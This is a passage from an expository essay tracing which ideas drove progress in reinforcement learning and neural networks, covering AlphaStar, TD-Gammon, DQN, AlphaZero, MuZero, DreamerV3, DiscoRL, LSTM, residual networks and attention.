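Vinyals and colleagues used ablations to measure how much several parts of AlphaStar contributed, on a smaller version of the problem with one map and one pairing of the game's three races. With main agents alone the Elo rating was 1540, and adding both kinds of exploiter raised it to 1824, an advantage that implies winning about 84% of games. Human data made a much larger difference. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, and was penalized during later training for straying too far from human play. Without any human data, the rating fell from 1540 to 149, below the 418 of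 the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent. The agent won 22% of its games against a fixed set of opponents when the value estimates that guide training used only its own view of the game, and 82% when they also used the opponent's view.

The prediction held up fairly well. Most of AlphaStar's parts existed before 2018, and imitating people, which mattered most in the ablations, was not a new idea. League training is new and general enough to use in other competitive games, so it counts as a modest conceptual advance. But Christiano had allowed for "a different training strategy", which could reasonably include league training. His wording was loose enough to cover almost anything short of a revolution, so his success is only weak evidence for his wider view. AlphaStar also did not do quite what the commenter had asked about. DeepMind wrote that, without prior knowledge, there was almost no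 chance of developing successful strategies in such a complex game.

For the students of 1990, the dates in the table matter more than the prediction, because only two of the listed parts existed by then. The students would have had to find the others, or adequate substitutes, and get them all to work together. A later StarCraft program suggests they would also have had many smaller problems to solve. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an agent that reused AlphaStar's main techniques but added new roles for agents in the league, a policy search guided by rules, and a more stable way of improving the policy.

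### Machines that rediscovered known methods

If a fairly simple search can find backpropagation, good graduate students could presumably find ideas of similar difficulty. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to make a computer discover whole learning algorithms from elementary mathematics. Each candidate was a short program with three parts. Setup set the starting values, Predict produced an answer, and Learn ran after the program received the correct answer. The researchers chose 65 operations from the school mathematics taught before calculus, so the programs had no ready-made derivatives.

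The search worked by evolution. It kept a population of programs. In each round, it picked a few at random, copied the best of them and made a random change to the copy, which then replaced the oldest program in the population. After many rounds, the search produced a two-layer neural network that learned by backpropagation.

The researchers had given the search a lot of help. They generated the training data with randomly weighted two-layer networks, so that a two-layer network was a perfect solution. They allowed only the operations that such a network and its training require (three in Setup, three in Predict and eight in Learn), and fixed the lengths of the three parts at 21, 3 and 9 instructions. The permitted operations included the step function, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. This is the slope of the hidden units in the solution, so the search only had to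 arrange the supplied operations correctly and didn't have to work out that derivative.

Random search failed to find a solution even with this help. The evolutionary search found backpropagation only when it had to solve many tasks, for instance 100, that each needed different weights. When it had to solve only one task, it copied the weights of the network that had generated the data into the program.

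Real and colleagues then ran a less restricted search on pairs of categories from a collection of small images. The search started from empty programs, with 58 operations available in Predict and Learn, and could vary the length of each part. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of categories that the search had not used. In a final test on full-size images, the best program scored 84.06%, against 82.22% for the two-layer network. This program, which lacked the usual hidden layer, multiplied pairs of inputs together, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length and accumulated its weights during training. Researchers already knew of similar techniques.

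This second search is better evidence that useful methods are not especially hard to find. But people had chosen the three-part template, which already contains the idea of learning from labelled examples. Real and colleagues acknowledged some "implicit bias" in the search space. For instance, programs handled one example at a time, so the search could not have found batch normalization.

A similar search rediscovered the main rule of Q-learning. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, looked for the loss that a reinforcement learning agent should minimise. Starting from random formulas and testing them on two simple control tasks, the search arrived at

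(Q(s, a) − [r + γ max Q(s′, b)])²

which is the square of the Q-learning error. When it used only one of the two tasks, it left out the discount factor γ. Here too, people had supplied many of the parts, including the network for estimating Q, a second copy of it for the next state, the maximum operation and gradient descent. The search did better when it started from the known formula. It then found a version that also penalises high Q-values, which resembled methods that other researchers had recently designed by hand. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, left more open by letting the search choose what the agent should predict. It came up with an alternative to value functions, but its rule still used bootstrapping, as TD learning does.

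More recent projects use language models to propose the changes. This makes rediscovery much less informative, because a language model's training data probably describes Q-learning many times. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) therefore prompts the model for an algorithm that does not use temporal-difference targets, Q-learning or policy gradients. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) instead improves an existing method, soft actor-critic (2018). Across 17 simulated control tasks, the median gain over the project's own version of that method was 39.8%. The gain was 0.9% on one walking task and 114% on one running task, and the gains depend partly on how good the starting version was.

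These experiments suggest that known ideas are fairly easy to find once somebody has specified the problem, the ingredients and a way to score the results. The students of 1990 would have had some of this, since they already believed in neural networks and would have had plenty of data to test them on. The searches give little evidence about how long it takes to come up with a good specification.

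### A weaker claim and a stronger one

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a weaker version of Christiano's view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He describes two schools of thought. The first, which he associates with Christiano, holds that people who try to do something in machine learning very quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The second holds that a method can be improved in a great many ways, which take thousands of person-years to find and together make it orders of magnitude more efficient.

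Byrnes mostly sides with the first school. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm of language models, apart from the transformer, have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He says it is a big "if" whether his account is right, and he does not think one case study is very strong evidence either way.

Unlike Christiano, Byrnes makes an exception for paradigm shifts, in which researchers try something different instead of doing the same thing more efficiently. He expects such a shift after language models. Both agree that people quickly exhaust a given approach, but Byrnes allows that the next approach may be hard to discover. Someone who thinks conceptual advances drive progress could therefore accept most of what he says about efficiency.

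The exception makes Byrnes's position easier to defend but harder to test, because someone has to decide what counts as doing something different. One disputed case is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Byrnes puts it among changes that are important but "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. One commenter argued that RLVR does improve efficiency, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one trained without it. The commenter also credited RLVR with abilities in advanced mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for earlier models. If the commenter is right, a large improvement came years after people had begun building language models, which counts against the first school, whereas RLVR doesn't count against that school under Byrnes's classification.

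A much stronger claim has also circulated on the forum where Christiano posted, that people have known how to build general intelligence for at least a decade because it requires only a model that predicts the world, a planner that chooses actions and a critic that judges the results. Those who make it cite AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could explain its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, so the definition leaves open how a real machine could approximate it.

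The three-part recipe is too coarse to explain why some systems work and others do not. Sutton's Dyna already had all three parts in 1990, when it could find its way around a small maze. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, although *AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that it did not use any search-based planning.

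## What each reinforcement-learning system added

AlphaStar's parts came from seven decades of research, and the other well-known reinforcement-learning systems since 1990 borrowed just as heavily. Their designers usually said what they had borrowed, so one can ask whether the rest was a new idea, an implementation detail or the discovery that an old method worked on a larger problem.

### TD-Gammon

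In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM examined whether TD methods could train neural networks on complex real-world problems in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*. His test case was backgammon. The game has more than 10^20 positions, too many for a table, and the dice create several hundred possible continuations per turn, too many for deep search.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes the resulting program. The network takes in a position and estimates how likely each side is to win an ordinary game or a "gammon", which counts double. To choose a move, TD-Gammon evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best. It plays both sides, starting from random weights. After each move, every weight changes by

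Δw = α(Y′ − Y) · [∇Y + λ∇Y₁ + λ²∇Y₂ + …]

Here Y is the network's estimate for the current position, Y′ is its estimate for the next one, and Y₁ and Y₂ are its estimates one and two moves earlier. ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weight, which backpropagation computes. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. With λ = 0.7, for example, the term for the estimate from five moves earlier has a factor of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y′.

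With only the raw board as input, a TD-Gammon network of 40 hidden units reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, and this version surpassed every earlier program. In 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games against top players. A later version, with more training and a two-move search, lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Experts changed how they played certain opening rolls because of TD-Gammon's analysis.

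The parts of Tesauro's system were all known. Samuel's checkers program had learned by self-play, and Anderson had combined TD learning with backpropagation. Tesauro discovered empirically that the combination could reach expert level on a large problem. He called it surprising that the network learned so much from the raw board.

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Pollack and Blair doubted that TD learning deserved the credit. They trained a similar network, with 20 hidden units, without TD learning or backpropagation. Their program added random noise to the network's weights and played the altered network against the original. If the altered network won enough games, the program moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the altered ones. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program,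 and their best networks won about 45%.

Pollack and Blair argued that backgammon itself makes learning easy. In games their network played against itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% while the players could still hit each other's pieces, so almost every move could affect the result. In many other games, an early blunder decides the result and the learner gains nothing from later moves.

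Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* by testing his 1992 networks against Pubeval. The network with 20 hidden units won 55.7% of its games, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and 40–45% was about as large as that between an average tournament player and a world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, the weights stayed so small that the network behaved almost linearly, so it probably missed how one feature's value depends on others.

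Tesauro's figures show that TD learning made a large difference, but Pollack and Blair were partly right that backgammon itself helped. Tesauro had written in 1995 that the dice forced the program to explore, made sure that games ended, and made the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. Early attempts to repeat his success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that the method suited only backgammon. For the next twenty years, TD-Gammon's method therefore did not seem very general.

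### DQN

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues started from TD-Gammon and asked what two decades of better hardware and larger networks could add. Their deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. Its input was the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output was a Q-value for each action. With the same settings for all seven games tested, it beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. The 2015 version, published in *Nature*, played 49 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29.

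DQN combined two methods that were decades old, Watkins's Q-learning and convolutional networks. But researchers had shown that Q-learning with a nonlinear network could diverge, meaning that its estimates grow without limit, and most of the field had moved to linear methods. DQN dealt with this instability in two ways.

One was experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had proposed in 1992. The agent stores each transition (state, action, reward and next state) in a memory and trains on random samples from it. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order gives the network much the same example over and over. The agent's behaviour also changes its data. If the best action switches from left to right, most new examples come from the right-hand side of the screen. Sampling at random from a million past transitions reduces both problems and lets the agent use each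 transition more than once.

DQN's other addition was the target network, which appeared in the 2015 version. Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, b), but the same network computes both Q estimates. If s and s′ are similar, an update that raises the first estimate by 0.1 may raise the second by nearly as much, so the error hardly shrinks. DQN computes the second estimate with a frozen copy of the network, which it refreshes every 10,000 updates.

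*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) calls freezing the target network a key innovation, but the idea had a close predecessor. According to Mnih and colleagues, a 2005 method called neural fitted Q-learning already trained each network towards targets from the previous one. It processed all its data in every round, which was too slow for large datasets. The target network similarly kept the source of the targets separate from the network being trained, while the agent trained on small batches.

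The *Nature* article reports an ablation of both parts on five games. The researchers trained each version for 10 million frames and recorded its highest average score.

| Game | Both | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 1006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| River Raid | 7446.6 | 4102.8 | 2867.7 | 1453.0 |
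| Seaquest | 2894.4 | 822.6 | 1003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

Replay alone did better than the target network alone on four of the five games, so replay, the older idea, contributed more. On Seaquest, though, either one alone scored far below the two together. The deep network was just as important. When a linear function replaced it, with replay and the target network still in place, the Breakout score was 3.0.

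Later work suggests that the target network and replay memory were implementation details. *CrossQ* (2019) reports that careful use of normalization layers removes the need for a target network, with no other change to the TD algorithm. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) describes a method that needs neither a target network nor a replay memory. It gets varied data by running many copies of the environment at once. In the paper's ablation, layer normalization, which rescales the values within a layer separately for each example, significantly improved performance on Atari.

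Researchers also used replay for years without understanding it well. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) found that a larger memory helped some algorithms a great deal and others not at all. The difference came from the n-step return, a target that adds up several real rewards before using an estimate. N-step returns helped even without the correction that theory requires when the data come from an older policy.

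DQN was very influential because it persuaded many researchers that deep networks and reinforcement learning could work together, but it contained little that was conceptually new. It also made no progress on the exploration problem. The 2015 agent scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a long series of moves before the first reward.

### AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and Expert Iteration

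TD-Gammon improved its network by comparing one position with the next. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Nature* in October 2017, got better training targets from search. It learned Go entirely from self-play, whereas AlphaGo had started from human games.

The network takes a board position and puts out a probability p(a) for each move and a number v, between −1 and 1, that predicts the winner. The program then runs Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006 that builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. One simulation works like this:

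1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree downwards. At each position, choose the move with the highest Q(s, a) + c · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)), where Q is the average result of the move so far, N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s, a) counts tries of the move, and c is a constant.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network to get its p and v.
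3. Pass v back up the tree and update the averages along the path.

The formula favours moves that the network rates as probable or that have scored well in the search so far, but a move loses part of its bonus each time the search tries it. After 1,600 simulations, the program turns the visit counts into move probabilities π. Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3, but the search visited A 300 times and B 1,200 times. The search then favours B, with probabilities of about 0.19 for A and 0.75 for B.

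At the end of the game, each position gets a result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then lowers the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖w‖²

The first term improves the prediction of the winner. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, so in the example the network learns to prefer B before any search. The last term, with a small constant k, keeps the weights from growing too large. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which find better moves for the network to imitate.

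After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. The same network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. By the Elo formula, the version without search should win about one game in 200,000 against the other, a rate too low to measure directly. Still, the network had learned much of what the search discovered, since even without search it was almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had used search to beat a professional player.

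Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its network design rather than its self-play loop. Silver and colleagues compared network designs on a fixed set of games and found that residual connections, a 2015 technique from image recognition, added about 600 Elo points. Using one network, instead of two, to choose moves and evaluate positions added about 600 more.

In 1960, Ronald Howard described policy iteration, the general scheme of alternately judging a policy and improving it. In 2014, Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained a network to imitate a slow planner on Atari games, but the planner did not use the network, so a better network could not lead to better planning. AlphaGo Zero also trained a network to imitate a planner, but its planner used the network, so each could improve the other.

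Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber found the same loop independently and called it Expert Iteration. They posted their work in May 2017, a month after Silver and colleagues submitted theirs to *Nature*. They described the tree search as a slow "expert" and the network as a fast "apprentice" that copies the search and then guides it. They tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Their program learned from scratch and beat MoHex 1.0, an earlier computer champion.

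Two groups reached the idea within months of each other, and Christiano recalled thinking of it too, so it does not seem to have been hard to find once deep networks and Monte Carlo tree search both worked well. There is still a good case for calling it a conceptual advance, because it was new and applies wherever search can improve on a network's first guess. Treating it as a new version of an old idea, policy iteration with a better search, leaves out the loop that made the method succeed.

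AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, tested how general the method was. Silver and colleagues removed features specific to Go, such as the use of the board's symmetry, and applied the same algorithm to chess and shogi. In a 1,000-game chess match reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. However, replacing human knowledge took a lot of computation, with 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generating the training games.

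### MuZero

AlphaZero needed the rules of each game to look ahead. MuZero, from Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, learned its own model instead. They posted it in 2019 and published it in *Nature* the following year. It uses three learned functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as screens, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
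- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The tree search works much as before, but it moves from one hidden state to the next without using the rules. To train the functions, MuZero runs its model through five steps of actions taken from real play. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the result or a later estimate, and the predicted policy with the move probabilities from the search. Backpropagation then adjusts all three functions together.

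In Dyna, the model is meant to predict the next state accurately. In MuZero, a model is good if planning with it gives the right rewards, values and actions. MuZero's loss doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the next screen, so the model can discard all other information about the world.

Breakout shows why it could help to train a model on what affects the score instead of on every pixel. The shrunken screen has 7,056 pixels, and the ball may take up only four of them. A model that loses the ball still gets more than 99.9% of the pixels right, but it is useless for playing the game. MuZero's loss penalises that mistake heavily and ignores background details that never affect the score.

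MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record on the standard set of 57 Atari games. In the board games, it was still given the list of legal moves for the current position. On Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers kept the network's size and the amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's objective with one based on Q-learning. This agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

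Two commenters in an online discussion, *What's the difference between newer Atari-playing AI and the older Deepmind one*, differ on how much MuZero added. One calls it "the big leap" because the same algorithm could play both Go and Atari. The other thinks that DeepMind's systems all build better approximations of dynamic programming, an exact calculation that works only for small problems. The second description is accurate, but it applies equally to TD-Gammon and to the many networks that diverged, so it cannot explain why some approximations work.

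A better argument for calling MuZero an extension is that it kept AlphaZero's search and most of its loss, and that other systems had already used its kind of model. Silver and colleagues' predictron (2016) learned an abstract model solely to predict values, and the value prediction network of Junhyuk Oh, Satinder Singh and Honglak Lee (2017) planned with a model that predicted rewards and values but not observations. The idea therefore dates from well after 1990, but before MuZero. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues stated it in a general form, which they called value equivalence. Two models are equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if one step of dynamic programming gives the same result with either model. A model then needs to be accurate only for the policies and value functions that the agent will use.

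The idea is new and general. MuZero's own contribution was to show that it worked at scale, and the credit is split much as it is for backpropagation. It is less clear how much the planning itself contributed. Jessica Hamrick and colleagues (2021) varied MuZero's planning across several kinds of task and found that it helped mainly during training, by supplying better targets and data. Shallow searches were often as good as deep ones, except on tasks that needed the hardest reasoning.

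The pure version of the idea also needs a lot of data, because rewards carry much less information than screens. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor, beat the average human score on Atari after the equivalent of two hours of play. One of its changes partly reverses MuZero's principle, although the commenter who admired MuZero described the changes as more of the same kind of thing. It trains the predicted hidden state to match the one computed from the next real screen, so the model has to keep track of what the agent will see. When the researchers removed that part, the average score fell by more than half.

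### DreamerV3

DreamerV3 again uses a model that predicts observations. Danijar Hafner and colleagues posted it in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2025. They used the same configuration for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. Reinforcement-learning methods usually need new settings for each kind of task, and finding them takes expertise and many trial runs.

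Its model compresses each observation into a set of discrete variables. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, predicts the variables that will follow an action. Other parts of the model reconstruct the observation and predict the reward. The agent imagines 15 steps ahead from states it has visited. A value network learns from these imagined sequences to predict future reward, and a policy network learns from them through REINFORCE, using the value estimates as a baseline.

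DreamerV3 has the same outline as Dyna, with networks in place of tables. In 1990, Schmidhuber proposed learning from a recurrent network's predictions of the world, and the two earlier versions of Dreamer already trained a policy inside a learned model. DreamerV3 mainly added techniques that keep learning stable when tasks differ in scale.

Rewards are a good example. One game may give a reward of 1 and another 1,000, and with an ordinary squared error the large numbers produce enormous updates. DreamerV3 compresses numbers with the function

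symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

Taking ln(1 + x) turns 1 into about 0.69 and 1,000 into about 6.91, so a thousandfold difference becomes a tenfold one. For rewards and values, the network predicts probabilities over ranges spaced on this scale, which makes the size of an update independent of the size of the target. The policy update also divides returns (total future rewards) by their typical spread, but only when the spread is greater than 1, because dividing by a very small spread would magnify noise in tasks where the agent has found almost no reward.

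In Minecraft, DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch, without human examples or a hand-designed series of easier tasks. To get them, a player must gather wood, make tools and mine iron in a randomly generated world. The researchers made one step easier by letting blocks break faster.

Hafner and colleagues removed individual parts of their system to measure what each contributed. Each stabilising technique helped on some tasks. The most important one controls how closely the model's predictions must agree with its encoding of observations. Performance fell much more when they blocked the model's learning signal from reconstructing observations than when they blocked the signals from rewards and values. MuZero's loss has no reconstruction term, so the best training signal for a model seems to depend on the rest of the system and on how much data the agent can collect.

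DreamerV3's advance came almost entirely from making known parts robust, and it introduced no new way for a machine to learn or decide. Experiments showed that a learned model could work in very different environments without adjustment, which many people in the field would not have expected in 1990 or even 2015. The techniques that made DreamerV3 robust don't stabilize every algorithm. In 2023, Ryan Sullivan and colleagues added them to PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, and found no general improvement, though the techniques did help on Atari when the agent received the raw scores.

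### DiscoRL

People designed the learning rules in all of these systems. The DiscoRL paper, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, describes a rule that a machine found. In 2020 they had studied whether a search could find alternatives to value functions and TD learning. DiscoRL applies that approach to much harder environments.

A DiscoRL agent outputs action probabilities, as usual, and also several lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, replaces a formula such as the Q-learning rule. It receives the agent's outputs and rewards over a stretch of experience and produces targets for the agent to move towards. Its weights start out random, so its targets are useless at first.

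To improve the meta-network, the researchers run many agents in different environments, all learning from it. They measure how well the agents perform after several updates, then backpropagate through those updates to compute how that performance would change with each weight of the meta-network. This is called the meta-gradient. After the search, the meta-network stays fixed, and new agents can learn from it.

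Oh and colleagues found one rule, Disco57, by training agents on the 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on those games, where 1 is human performance, and beat MuZero. The score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Those games are not a fair test of generality because the search had used them, but Disco57 also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels that the search had not used. A second rule, Disco103, came from a search that added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks. It did well on environments outside that search, including Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Rules improved as the researchers added more varied and complex environments to the search.

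The unlabelled numbers often changed sharply shortly before a large reward or before a change in the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the available actions. They contained information about these events that the agent's policy and value estimates lacked. Like the rule from 2020, this rule still used bootstrapping, although it predicted different quantities from those in TD learning.

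These results are evidence that people had missed something useful. After more than thirty years of hand-designed rules, a search found one that worked better on several benchmarks, and part of its advantage seems to come from predicting quantities that standard methods ignore. But people had supplied many of the concepts. The agent had a policy and learned by moving towards targets, and the researchers also gave it an ordinary action-value prediction so that the search could focus on finding something else. The search used gradient descent.

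Whether DiscoRL contains a conceptual advance depends on whether anyone can state what it found. The rule is a large collection of weights, and saying that it predicts future entropy and large rewards describes only part of what it does. Researchers could help settle the question by writing a rule by hand that predicts those two quantities and testing whether it keeps most of DiscoRL's advantage over older methods. If it did, the search would have led people to a general idea they had overlooked. If not, the advantage could come from many small adjustments that no short description captures.

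It is also hard to know how much DiscoRL's search method mattered. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note a severe lack of comparisons between methods for finding such rules. A different method with the same computing power and environments might have found an equally good rule, possibly one that people could read.

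## Network architectures and generative models

DQN, AlphaGo Zero and DreamerV3 all depended on deep networks, which hardly anyone could train well in 1990. Backpropagation was already popular by then, but networks trained with it took another two decades to beat other methods at image recognition. MIT Technology Review attributes their eventual success to growing computing power. That explains much of the delay, but the backward pass also had a problem that gets worse with every layer.

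### Vanishing gradients

During the backward sweep, each layer multiplies the derivative by a weight and by the slope of the unit's activation function. The logistic function's slope is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the unit's total input is zero. If the weights are 1, a derivative that passes back through 20 layers shrinks to at most 0.25²⁰, or about 10⁻¹², of its original size. A learning rate that suited the last layer would leave the first layer practically unchanged.

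Larger weights do not reliably stop gradients from vanishing. A weight of 4 cancels the sigmoid's maximum slope of 0.25 only while the unit's total input stays near zero. An input of 1 makes the total 4, where the slope is about 0.018, so the derivative shrinks to 7% of its size in a single layer. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Parameter initialization*, give the general result that gradients vanish exponentially with depth if the weights are badly chosen or the units sit on the flat parts of their curves. Derivatives can also explode, since a factor of 1.5 per layer grows to about 3,300 over 20 layers. This is easier to fix because researchers can cap the large gradients, as Irie and Gershman (2025) note in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*.

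Recurrent networks have the problem in its worst form. They read a sequence one item at a time, and backpropagation treats every step as another layer, so a passage of 100 words acts like a network with 100 layers. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this in 1991. Six years later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, gave the network a separate memory, called the cell, and updated it by addition. In its modern form, the LSTM update is

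c_t = r_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · z_t

Here c_t is the content of the cell after step t and z_t is the new information. The network computes the gates r_t and i_t, numbers between 0 and 1, at each step to set how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. A third gate sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. In the 1997 version r_t was always 1, so an error could pass back along the cell through any number of steps without shrinking. Felix Gers and colleagues made r_t adjustable in 2000. Even with r_t at 0.99, 37% of the signal survives 100 steps, whereas a factor of 0.25 at each step would leave about 10⁻⁶⁰ of it.

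Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that LSTM could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart, and that it succeeded in many more runs than earlier recurrent methods. Their tasks were artificial, but LSTM later became a standard method for speech and translation. Its additive path made a known method, backpropagation, work over long sequences. The gates are closer to a new concept, because they let a network learn what to remember and for how long.

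### What changed by 2012

Networks that process a single input, such as a picture, had the same problem across their layers. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) reports that researchers do not seem to have trained deep ones successfully before 2006, and that the later successes all used new ways of initializing or training the weights. A common one was pre-training, in which each layer first learned from unlabelled data.

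Starting from small random weights lets hidden units become different from each other, but the weights can easily be too small. Suppose each unit receives 100 independent inputs of typical size 1. With random weights of typical size 0.05, the totals have a typical size of √100 × 0.05 = 0.5. If every layer halves the signal, about a millionth of it remains after 20 layers. With weights of typical size 0.1, the signal keeps its size. Glorot and Bengio set the initial weights according to the number of connections into and out of each layer, as a compromise between preserving the forward signal and the gradient. Fleuret reproduces one of their results, on 100,000 images of simple shapes. A network of depth five with the new initialization misclassified 50.47% of test images, compared with 59.47% for a support vector machine, a strong older method.

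Another remedy was to change the curve. A rectified unit outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active, and the derivative passes through without shrinking. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot and colleagues, 2011) reported that networks of such units could reach their best performance without pre-training, provided they had large labelled datasets. Kunihiko Fukushima had used the same function in a vision network in 1969. The later researchers found by experiment that networks trained better with it than with the smooth curves that had made backpropagation possible.

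Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a network that combined rectified units and convolution, which they trained on graphics processors using the competition's labelled photographs. It had only eight layers of weights. In a smaller test, they found that rectified units reached a given training error about six times as fast as units with a smooth curve. That speedup equals several years of hardware progress, and it was available to researchers much earlier. But Schmidhuber's group set its 2010 handwriting record without pre-training or rectified units. For networks of this depth, the missing pieces were computing power, labelled data and implementation details, so the 2012 win fits the view that the ideas were old.

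Much deeper networks needed a different architecture. In 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published highway networks, in which gates like those of LSTM let each layer pass on part of its input unchanged. Later that year Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft removed the gates. Each block of layers in their residual network computes a correction and adds it to the block's input:

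h_{i+1} = h_i + f(h_i)

If the slope of f is 0.01, 20 blocks multiply the derivative by 10⁻⁴⁰ without the shortcut and by 1.01²⁰, or about 1.22, with it. The team trained a 152-layer network and won that year's ImageNet competition.

Without shortcuts, He and colleagues' 56-layer network had a higher error than their 20-layer one, even on the training images. Vanishing gradients probably don't fully explain this, because the network used batch normalization and its gradients looked healthy. They suggested that extra layers are hard to train because an ordinary layer has to learn to copy its input to avoid making the network worse. A residual block's shortcut copies the input by default. This shortcut is LSTM's additive path, applied across layers instead of time steps, where it turned out to solve a second problem besides vanishing gradients.

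### Attention and the transformer

By 2014, recurrent networks could translate whole sentences. One network compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another produced the translation from that list. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the list was a bottleneck, since a 50-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one.

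"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" uses attention, which lets the network that writes the translation look back at the source sentence. Before producing each word, this network scores every source position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of what the network that reads the source recorded at those positions. The weights change smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can train the attention step together with the rest of the system, and nobody has to mark which French word corresponds to which English one. The system translated from English to French about as well as the best system based on statistics about short phrases.

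The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, computes three lists of numbers for each word in a text: a query, a key and a value. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The product of one word's query with another word's key sets how much of the second word's value goes into the new representation of the first. For all words together, the formula is

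softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum, so the results add up to 1. Suppose d is 4 and the products of one query with three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are 10, 20 and 30, the output is about 14.2. The formula divides by √d because products of long lists tend to be large. Without this division, the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one key, and its gradient would almost vanish.

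The transformer removed recurrence, and that matters at least as much as what it added. An LSTM network cannot process the hundredth word of a text until it has finished the ninety-ninth, but a transformer can process every position of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors very well. A mask stops each position from using later words, so the network can still learn to predict the next word. An error can also pass between two distant words in a single attention step instead of through a long chain of multiplications.

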